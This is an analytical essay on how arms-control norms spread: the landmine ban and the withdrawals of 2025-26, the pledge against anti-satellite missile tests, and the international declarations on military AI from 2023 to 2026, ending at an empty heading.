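An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close. Armies lay mines to slow attackers and guard positions, and a mine can stay live for decades after the soldiers have gone. In 1990 most governments considered mines ordinary military equipment. Seven years later, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, which prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must also destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and help victims. They may withdraw on six months' notice, though not during a war.

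Campaign groups, the Red Cross and a few middle powers led by Canada set the norm against anti-personnel landmines. None of them stood to gain a military advantage if other governments gave up their mines, and they could do little to reward or threaten those governments. By contrast, when China accepted the nuclear test ban, the other nuclear powers that had signed were its military rivals.

### From six organisations to 122 governments

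Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons treated mine victims in many war zones, called for a complete ban in 1994. Governments first tried to tighten the existing protocol on mines, and China accepted the amended version. But the conference that amended it worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban.

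In October 1996 Canada invited governments that already favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. Governments that opposed the ban could stay away, but they couldn't block the treaty. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for a ban, said the treaty showed what small and middle powers could do with civil society (Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*).

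| Date | What governments had done | Number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Taken part fully in the first Ottawa meeting | 50 |
| May 1997 | Supported a ban, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count | 60 |
| June 1997 | Signed a declaration in Brussels calling for a treaty that year | 97 |
| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 122 |
| March 1999 | Ratified the treaty by the day it took effect | 44 |
| November 2025 | Joined as full members | 166 |
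| November 2026 | Remained or become members | 162 |

The figures for signatures, ratifications and membership up to 2025 come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by the campaign's research arm. The latest total comes from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Both organisations want the ban to succeed, which is more likely to bias their legal arguments than their counts.

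The cascade began in the middle of 1997. Support for the ban grew by about ten states in the seven months before May and by thirty-seven in the weeks that followed. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point in May, when sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported the ban. They thought Britain and France, which both produced mines, might have helped to set off the cascade by backing the treaty that summer.

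The jump is a little smaller than it looks, because the table counts different kinds of acts and a conference gives every undecided government the same deadline. Signing was also easier than ratifying. When the treaty took effect fifteen months later, only about a third as many governments had ratified it as had signed it.

### How the campaigners made their case

Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treated the campaign as a hard test of whether people outside government can teach states what their interests are, because the subject was weapons. His explanation starts with the information campaigners provided. They took a question that had belonged to military engineers and described it in medical terms. A mine drives soil, bone and pieces of shoe up into the leg, so surgeons usually have to amputate. By one rough but widely repeated estimate, mines killed or injured about 26,000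 people a year, most of them civilians. Hospital workers reported the injuries, and officials had less reason to suspect them than to suspect a rival government.

The campaigners also tied the new norm to older ones, a tactic Price calls grafting. The laws of war already forbade weapons that harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately or cause needless suffering, and governments had recently agreed to ban chemical weapons. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Campaigners therefore had to show that mines violated a principle governments already claimed to follow, rather than defend a new one.

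Critics of a weapon normally have to show that an army can manage without it. Campaigners then reversed this burden of proof by demanding that armies explain publicly why mines were worth the harm, and few armies had a good answer ready. In 1996 a Red Cross study of twenty-six conflicts, written with military experts, found little evidence that mines had made a decisive difference. The same year, fifteen retired American generals and admirals told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. To defence ministries, these military figures were the authoritative insiders whom Checkel expected to be most persuasive.

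Price also gave weight to social pressure and emulation, which became more important as support grew. A government that stayed out in late 1997 had to explain why it had not joined most of the states it liked to be compared with. Japan had sympathised with American requests for exemptions during the final negotiations in Oslo, but it signed in December, after the conference had refused the requests and the United States had withdrawn. Many other signatories had few mines or none, so they gave up almost nothing by signing.

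Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection that states sign what they would have done anyway applies to many members of this treaty, but not to all. Thirty-six of the members that ICBL-CMC listed in 2025 had once produced mines, and 94 had destroyed stockpiles totalling more than 55 million mines. Armies routinely replace old weapons, but they seldom destroy a whole class of them and buy no more.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared the mine campaign with others, including those against nuclear weapons, and concluded that a campaign needs high uncertainty about policy, an issue it can reframe, substantial resources and strategic partners to succeed. The mine campaign had all four. Policy was uncertain because armies had never seriously examined how much they needed mines, so an outside study could influence the debate.

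### The states that never joined

Thirty-five states are outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. By ICBL-CMC's count, more than fifty states have produced anti-personnel mines and as many as forty have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). In 2025 twelve non-members still made mines or had not ruled out making them, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them. China, one of the other eight, had no known active production but had not promised to refrain from it.

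It is hard to say how much of this restraint the norm caused, because a country with a large stockpile of mines has little reason to make more. Restraint also gives little protection when a country has promised nothing, since it can restart production whenever it likes. Russian forces, for example, have used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and markings on some show that Russian factories made them as recently as 2021.

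The United States came closest to following the norm from outside. It halted exports in October 1992, before most governments had considered a ban, and it is still one of the three largest donors to mine clearance. It refused to sign mainly because its commanders wanted mines to defend South Korea. Since 2014, though, its policy has changed direction repeatedly:

- In 2014 the Obama administration gave up production and ruled out use anywhere except the Korean peninsula.
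- In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed the military to develop and produce mines again, a change that the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2022) described as contrary to a global consensus.
- In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the limits and promised not to transfer mines to anyone.
- In November and December 2024 the same administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.
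- In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed the limits on use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

Open-source researchers have since found evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, so this would not have broken the norm even if the United States were a member. Except for Biden's decision on Ukraine, when he put the war ahead of his own two-year-old policy, the American position on anti-personnel mines has followed changes of president so closely that it seems unlikely the military or the wider government ever settled the question.

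### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that his government would prepare to leave too. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

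All five gave Russia as the reason. The four ministers wrote that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". The Finnish prime minister conceded that his country faced no immediate military threat but said that leaving would help it prepare. Under the treaty, a member that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over, so a government that thinks it may need mines in a war has to leave while it is still at peace.

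The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed under the treaty. In March 2025, press reports mentioned a figure of one million. Finland plans to begin producing one million mines in 2028.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't fully explain the timing of the withdrawals, because it was already three years old. ICBL-CMC collected what the countries' armies had said in the meantime. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty and advised against leaving. Their commander said on television that more modern weapons worked better, that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that somebody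 would have to watch the minefields around the clock. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. So nearly three years into the war, officers in countries bordering Russia were still making the campaigners' argument that the mines had little military value.

None of the military assessments that ICBL-CMC cites explains what changed over the next three months. Finland finished a government review in March 2025 but did not publish it. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that Poland had cited Ukraine's experience to justify its exit without presenting any data that mines had stopped Russian troops, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*. Ministers in 2025 only had to say that they wanted the option of using mines, whereas campaigners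 in the 1990s had forced armies to prove that they needed them.

The United States had just sent mines to Ukraine, and European governments were becoming less sure that it would defend them. Both developments may also have made leaving the treaty easier. By acting together, the four ministers ensured that none of their countries would face criticism alone. These explanations are guesses based on the order of events, and confidential intelligence about Russian plans could explain the same timing.

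Other members objected, but the public reaction was "relatively muted", according to ICBL-CMC. At least twenty-two states individually expressed deep concern, as did the African states as a group, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross. The departing governments cared a great deal about what their allies thought, but most of their allies said nothing. Only seven of the twenty-two states were in NATO, although twenty-six NATO members belonged to the treaty and were not leaving.

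### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw, because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its lawyers relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state do this after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argued that Ukraine had joined the ban relying on 1994 assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would not use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had removed this basis for joining.

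ICBL-CMC reply that members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and that the treaty allows neither reservations nor withdrawal during a war. Ukraine knew this when it joined. They also argue that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances doesn't apply in armed conflict. Their argument from the text of the Mine Ban Treaty is strong, since a weapons ban that lapsed on invasion would have very little effect. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

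The suspension came after years of partial compliance. Ukraine was required to destroy its stockpile by June 2010 and never did. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian groups posted online about 3D-printed anti-personnel mines they had made for drones to drop, and one group claimed to take orders directly from the military. But Ukraine's official report of April 2025 stated, in capital letters, that nobody produced anti-personnel mines in the country, which suggests that the government still thought the norm mattered.

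### Whether the norm was ever internalised

The five governments that left had not reached the stage of following the norm without discussing it. Latvia asked its army whether the ban was still worth keeping, and the army answered with a calculation about costs and military value. Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because campaigners had linked the mine ban to that older prohibition. Several governments accuse Russia of using chemical agents in Ukraine, yet none of the five has proposed leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison isn't exact, because Russia formally belongs to that convention and few officers believe gas would help them defend a border.

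There is also good evidence that the threat from Russia mattered. Five of the six NATO members that border Russia (counting those that border its exclave of Kaliningrad) left the treaty, and no other member did. Norway, the sixth, stayed and criticised those that left. It had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, so it was probably more committed to the treaty than they were, but its border with Russia is also short and remote. One case isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference.

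A state with a dangerous neighbour may still join the ban, as Lebanon did on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Lebanon had given its security situation as a reason to stay out since the early 2000s, and neither of its neighbours, Israel and Syria, is a member. But it was giving up much less than Finland had. Lebanon says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024.

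The most likely explanation combines the two. The five governments had accepted the ban as a sensible policy for an army that didn't need mines, and they kept to it for as long as they believed that. Arguments about military usefulness had helped win their support, so the norm was vulnerable once ministers began to doubt those arguments, even though the moral case, that mines mostly hurt civilians whoever lays them, had not changed.

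### The four questions applied to the landmine ban

Private reasoning about mines changed in some armies. The Latvian and Estonian assessments are better evidence of this than speeches in Geneva, because the officers were advising their own governments on whether to stay in the treaty. But both commanders gave practical reasons, and both countries had been members for about twenty years. Their armies may have come to see mines as unnecessary because they no longer had any. No comparable internal documents show what governments were thinking in 1997.

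Concern about their image certainly influenced governments' decisions to adopt the ban. They joined in clusters around conferences, and the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty has always attracted votes from states that won't accept its obligations. In December 2024, 173 countries voted in favour, nine more than then belonged to the treaty. Singapore, a non-member, voted in favour while stating that countries have a right to acquire arms for self-defence. Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment in October 2024, six months before it announced that it would leave. However, dozens of governments destroyed their stockpiles after signing, which they could have avoided if they had only wanted approval.

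There is little sign that governments were copying one admired actor. Canada led the process, but states with very different relations with Canada joined the ban. Canada has not left, so nobody can test whether they would follow it out. The United States never joined, but it transferred mines to Ukraine four months before the Baltic states and Poland announced that they planned to leave. Although this timing might suggest imitation, the governments that followed were those near Russia rather than those closest to Washington.

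The ban's advocates in the 1990s could offer few rewards and make few threats. The United States wanted exemptions and didn't get them, and its allies signed without it. Funding for mine clearance gave contaminated countries some reason to join, since members have the right to seek assistance, but it doesn't explain why rich countries with no mines to clear gave up their stocks. Donors haven't withheld this funding as a penalty either. Ukraine still received 28 per cent of all clearance funding in 2025, while it was making and laying mines in breach of the treaty.

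## The pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles

Charities and middle powers had asked stronger states to give up landmines, but the strongest state made the first pledge on anti-satellite missiles. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop testing missiles that destroy satellites. She called on other governments to make the same promise and establish it as a norm, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022). The United States was a military rival of Russia and China, two of the states whose tests worried it most.

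### How a test harms everyone in orbit

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a satellite. A test is destructive if the missile breaks up a satellite. The fragments orbit at several kilometres per second, so even a small one can wreck a spacecraft, and nobody has a way to remove them. Air drag soon slows low fragments until they burn up, but higher ones can stay in orbit for decades.

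In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites at an altitude of about 860 kilometres. The test created over 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and over 2,500 were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) by the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space security and supports the pledge. In November 2021 Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces. That test took place about 80 kilometres above the orbit of the International Space Station, whose crew had to take shelter several times, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). By contrast, when the United States shot down a crippled spy satellite in 2008 at only 241 kilometres, all the debris fell back within forty days.

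Debris threatens every satellite that crosses its path, including those of the country that created it and of that country's partners. In 2013 a piece from China's 2007 test hit a Russian satellite, according to Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban*. Brazil and the Philippines have argued that poorer countries run the greatest risk, because they own few satellites and are less able to track or avoid debris. Weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have left 6,904 catalogued pieces, with 2,773 of them still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026). Most of the pieces still in orbit come from China's 2007 test.

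### Who joined, and what they gave up

Canada made the pledge in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Australia was the ninth country to make it. The Netherlands, Austria and Italy brought the total to 13 in early 2023, according to *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023). The members of the European Union made the commitment together in June 2023, which brought the total to 35. Costa Rica and Norway joined by October. The latest count in the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), from November 2024, is 38 countries.

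More than half of the adopters joined through one joint statement, and only one more state joined in the year after October 2023. This doesn't look like a cascade. The 38 adopters make up about a fifth of the UN's members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested as a threshold.

Far more governments were willing to endorse the pledge than to make it. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, lists the votes:

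- **Against:** Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria.
- **Abstaining:** India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo and Zimbabwe.

North Korea, which normally votes against anything the United States sponsors, did not vote on the resolution. The resolution doesn't commit any country to the norm. Audrey Schaffer, then director for space policy at the US National Security Council, said that 155 votes were not enough and that the norm needed a "critical mass" of pledges.

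The number of pledges is also a poor measure of how many states could have carried out a test. The table compares all UN members with two smaller groups. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) lists the first group, thirteen states that have developed or are developing ways to attack space systems, including jamming, lasers and missiles. The second group is the four states that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

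| Group | Voted for the resolution, December 2022 | Had made the pledge by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members | 155 | 37 |
| Thirteen states with counterspace programmes | 8 | 7 |
| Four states that have carried out destructive missile tests | 1 | 1 |

Thirty of the 37 adopters have no counterspace programme on that list, so they gave up nothing they had or were building. New Zealand's foreign minister said as much when she announced her country was joining. Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave up an option they might one day have wanted. Of the states that have carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test, only the United States, which introduced the pledge, has adopted it.

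Schaffer answered that pledges from states without anti-satellite missiles still help establish what counts as acceptable behaviour. That may be true, but it would take many such pledges to make up for the absence of Russia, China and India.

### The charge that the pledge cost nothing

Russia and China said the United States had given up only what it no longer needed. Russian diplomats complained that some states would keep a sword while others lost their shield, and pointed out that the United States had proposed a halt only after its own tests had succeeded. China's delegate at the UN called the initiative "a cheat move".

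Good evidence supports part of this charge. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. In July 2021, four months before the Russian test, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had already told American forces to limit long-lived debris, and his department became one of the pledge's earliest supporters. Under the pledge, the United States can still develop such missiles, use them in a war, test similar interceptors against ballistic missiles, and fire at empty points in space. An official from an allied country told Sooi that the wording reflected an American wish to keep "a certain flexibility to operate in space". In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the pledge had very little depth for the country that proposed it.

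The Secure World Foundation thinks destructive anti-satellite missiles have little military use. Everyone can see who fired one, the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite achieves little against a network of hundreds.

But the charge is weaker when Russia or China makes it. Both had already destroyed satellites, and both could keep improving their missiles with deliberate near misses, as China has done since 2007. The pledge would restrict newcomers more. Iran objected that it would favour states that already had the weapon, and a South African representative told Sooi that developing countries should not be "blocked" from reaching the same level. A Chinese expert whom Sooi interviewed thought India had carried out its 2019 test to show that it was one of the space powers. The pledge would prevent other countries from using a test to show the same.

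The same expert gave a more specific reason for China's opposition. A state that has shown its missile works has no technical need for another test, the expert said, but it may want one in a crisis to signal resolve, and the pledge would take that option away. The expert added that opposing the resolution didn't mean China was planning a test.

Schaffer said that the United States was more dependent on space than any other country, so it probably gains the most when countries stop creating debris. Those who set norms may often choose restraints that are easy for them to accept, so there is reason to doubt that the pledge involved much sacrifice, but the debris is just as dangerous to everyone else.

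### A treaty on weapons or a promise about one act

Russia, China and India all say they would prefer a binding treaty. Russia and China have proposed one that would ban states from placing weapons in orbit and from threatening or using force against objects in space. India said it abstained because the resolution did not lead to a verifiable treaty covering all threats in space, and because debris was a matter for a different UN committee. India was more flexible than the other two because it was also open to voluntary norms.

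Russia has also promoted its own pledge, which it made in 2004, not to be the first to place weapons in outer space. By October 2025 another 37 countries had made the same pledge, almost exactly as many as had made the American one. The Soviet Union had already placed more than a dozen weapons in orbit between 1963 and 1982, and there is some evidence that Russia has tested other weapons in orbit since 2017.

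The United States rejects the Russian and Chinese draft treaty because it doesn't adequately cover missiles fired from the ground and because nobody could verify it effectively, according to Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test, Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space* (2026). A weapon in orbit is also hard to define. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) gives an example of technology with both military and civilian uses: a Chinese satellite, built to grab and move other objects, that towed a dead satellite out of its orbit in 2022. An inspector could not tell from the satellite's design whether its owner meant to clear debris or attack somebody.

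A destructive test leaves a cloud of fragments that several countries can track. The State Department called the American commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Samson argues in *Shifting Out of Neutral* that such tests are easy enough to define for a binding treaty with its own verification system. The American approach is therefore compatible with a treaty, though a much narrower one than Russia and China want.

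The American reply is convincing about verification but less so about what counts as a test. Anyone with good radar can see that a missile has destroyed a satellite, but not whether the launch was a test. The United States said it destroyed the satellite in 2008 to protect people on the ground from toxic fuel, but some observers thought this was an excuse to answer China's test the year before. The Chinese expert pointed out that the United States could do the same again without admitting to a test. The pledge also doesn't answer Russia's question about where anti-satellite tests end and missile-defence tests begin.

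### Five years without a destructive test

Nobody has publicly reported a missile destroying a satellite since November 2021. This alone is weak evidence of a norm, because such tests were already rare. Four took place between January 2007 and November 2021, about one every four years. If tests happened at random at that rate, a gap of five years would occur a little more than a quarter of the time. Eleven years also passed between the American shot of 2008 and India's test of 2019, before any state had made the pledge.

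Governments' statements about the tests are better evidence. Seven critics of the pledge, including Russia and China, called it "a step in the right direction" but "insufficient" in a joint statement in October 2022. They did not defend destructive tests. The Chinese expert thought that international pressure and legal liability already gave states reason to avoid such tests, even without the pledge. This suggests that there is some disapproval of debris among the hold-outs too, though China turned to non-destructive tests after 2007, long before the American announcement.

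China's reported weapon test in October 2026 fits this reading. Fakti's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, citing Reuters, reports that China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from the ground. Nobody has confirmed a hit. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites two sources who said the test left no debris that could endanger other spacecraft. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test. Even if China had made the pledge, it would not have covered this test, because the weapon was already in orbit and its target was not a satellite. The test is harder to reconcile with China's own draft treaty, which would forbid placing weapons in orbit.

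The United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it too has weapons in orbit, without describing them. If a norm has developed, it concerns debris, not the wider competition to attack satellites. It is unclear how firmly Washington still supports the pledge. The Secure World Foundation urged the new administration in 2025 to keep it. A presidential order that December stressed the Space Force's role in attack as well as defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Order Underlines Space Force's Counterspace Mission*.

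### Applying the four questions

Some governments' private reasoning about debris seems to have changed. Before the UN vote, the United States and the Secure World Foundation held informal briefings for diplomats. A South African representative told Sooi that these had convinced officials at home and were a main reason for the country's support. Checkel expected argument to work best in small settings like these. But the foundation that helped give the briefings also published Sooi's study, and diplomats may prefer to say that facts persuaded them. South Africa still hadn't made the pledge, which its representative attributed to a lack of technical and legal expertise. There is no comparable sign of persuasion in Russia, China or India. Austin's memo suggests that the Pentagon had formed its own view before the United States asked anyone else to join.

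The *audience* explains more, including why so many states voted for the pledge but didn't make it. Governments were conforming to different reference groups. A country without anti-satellite missiles gives up nothing by joining, so most of the states that stayed out can't have done so to protect a military capability. A diplomat from the Non-Aligned Movement told Sooi that some members had abstained for fear of offending Russia, China or India, and that supporters risked appearing to take the American side. The movement opposed the pledge by default until one member spoke in favour. All 37 states that had made the pledge by October 2023 were Western states or their allies, and Canada named good relations with its allies as one reason for its vote.

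Japan came closest to *following one actor*. Its ambassador said in September 2022 that Japan "joins the US commitment announced in April", according to SpaceNews. Germany and Austria argued for a wider ban on destructive tests but made the same narrower promise as the United States. They may have been copying it, but identical promises also make it easier to count the states that have joined and to criticize any that break their word. Canada had opposed the destruction of objects in space for nearly forty years, so it did not need the American example. If the United States resumed destructive tests, its allies' response would show how much their restraint had depended on that example.

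No *rewards or threats* tied to the pledge are publicly known. Many adopters depend on the United States for protection, so loyalty to an ally is hard to separate from material interest. But Austria made the pledge even though it belongs to no military alliance. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, yet by October 2023 it had said only that it was considering a pledge. Its representative told Sooi that states with the missiles should be the ones to promise not to test them.

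## International declarations on military AI, 2023 to 2026

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan supplies, recommend targets and steer drones. Since 2023 governments have issued several texts on how to do this responsibly. The texts list voluntary precautions, such as testing a system before use and keeping a human accountable for its results, but none of them bans a weapon. Nobody outside an army can see whether it tested its targeting software before using it, whereas several countries can track the debris left when a missile destroys a satellite.

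The declarations come from two overlapping efforts. The United States wrote a declaration and asked other governments to endorse it, much as it had with its pledge on anti-satellite missiles. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States supported both efforts until February 2026, when it declined to sign the text of the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 governments signed that day, although 61 had endorsed the previous summit's text.

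### Four texts in three years

The summits grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament asking the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that was much milder than a treaty (REAIM, 2023). Most of its 25 points record shared views. For example, the endorsers recognised that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too late and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early. They also agreed that humans should remain responsible for decisions, and invited states to develop national strategies. Human rights experts complained that the text did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that an AI system could escalate a war, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations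 urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

That newspaper counted more than 60 endorsers, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57. Both counts include the United States and China, though some later reports mistakenly leave China out. The organisers did not invite Russia, and Ukraine did not attend. Courthouse News reported that about twenty other states attended but had not signed by the end of the summit.

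The United States presented its own declaration on military AI at the same summit. The final version, reproduced in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures. Under these measures, armies must follow the laws of war when they use AI and must keep it within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They should also minimise accidents and unintended bias. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The total reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, written for the Pentagon's news service.

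China did not endorse the American declaration, although it had signed the Dutch and South Korean text. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that China and Russia may have objected more to the United States having written the declaration than to its contents. But the American text had more specific measures than the one China signed, which could also explain why China did not endorse it.

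The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, drew participants from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Its Blueprint for Action went further than the Hague text. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, highlighted three points: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews, and rules for handling data. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and governments were now moving "more towards action", Swissinfo reported. The United States and Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reports that South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, and that the summits were meant to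 keep any single nation from dominating the discussion.

| Text | Who led it | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | 57 to just over 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | United States | 47 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea and four co-hosts | 61 | Yes | No |
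| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

### Whether allies followed Washington out

Forty-one per cent of the 85 states at A Coruña signed on the day, compared with about 64 per cent of the countries represented in Seoul. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists ten more states that endorsed the text over the next five months. Some of the shortfall in February was therefore due to delay, but the later total is still well below the number of states that had endorsed the Seoul text by that summit's closing session.

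Most of the United States' closest allies stayed when it left. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that other governments left because they had been following the United States, since its closest allies should then have been the first to go. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea all signed on the day. The Spanish list also includes Japan, Australia and the Philippines, which have defence treaties with the United States, and 24 of the 32 NATO members. The eight missing members are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

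An American refusal had also done little damage a year earlier. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the statement of a general AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance complained of "excessive regulation". *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, a column by Parmy Olson, reports that about 60 of the more than 100 countries represented signed anyway. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity. Olson considered the text so vague that it would do almost nothing for safety. If so, signing committed governments to very little, which may be why so many signed without the United States.

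### A more demanding text

The summits' hosts had asked for more each time. The table compares the Hague text with the Pathways to Action that REAIM (2026) published.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Personnel should sufficiently understand the systems they use | Operators and commanders should have structured training before a system enters use |
| Testing | States see a need to assess risks | States should write testing requirements into doctrine and purchasing, with certification where appropriate |
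| Records | No specific measure | States should keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents |
| Organisation | States are welcome to develop national strategies | Departments should consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI |
| Contact with other states | States should exchange good practices | States should also explore visits to facilities and consider ways to communicate in a crisis |

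These are still modest requests. The drafters qualified many of them with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where consistent with national security", and presented the whole list as an invitation. They also left out the most serious limit in the Seoul text. SpaceWar's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that governments in Seoul had agreed to "maintain human control and involvement" in the use of nuclear weapons. So a government that signed in Seoul and refused in A Coruña was not objecting to a tighter restriction on nuclear weapons. The new burden was mostly administrative, but a defence ministry would have to pay for it, and a parliament could later ask whether the ministry had done the work.

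Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. She did not name the governments. Her explanation fits both the change in the text and the Paris summit, where a vaguer statement still drew about 60 signatures, though the United States did not sign.

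It explains the American refusal less well. The United States had promoted ten measures of its own in 2023 and endorsed the Blueprint the next year, so it had already accepted much of what Spain asked for. But its government had since changed, and the Trump administration had already turned down the far vaguer Paris statement. This suggests that the administration objected to international agreements of this kind more than to particular paragraphs.

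### Strained relations between Washington and its allies

Several delegates and other attendees gave Reuters a different reason for the low number of signatories. They said that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A government that depends on American protection might well avoid signing a declaration the United States had just refused to sign, even without being threatened.

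This could explain why Poland and the Baltic states did not endorse the text, since they rely heavily on the United States to deter Russia. But Finland, Norway and Romania are also close to Russia, and they endorsed it. Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection.

Quarrels between Washington and Europe probably explain only part of the fall in endorsements. By July, the Spanish list had 16 fewer states than had endorsed the Seoul text. Even if all eight missing NATO members had endorsed the Seoul text, at least eight states outside the alliance must have dropped out too. The quarrels may have made some of those governments nervous, but the more specific text is a likelier reason for most of them.

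### The prisoner's dilemma

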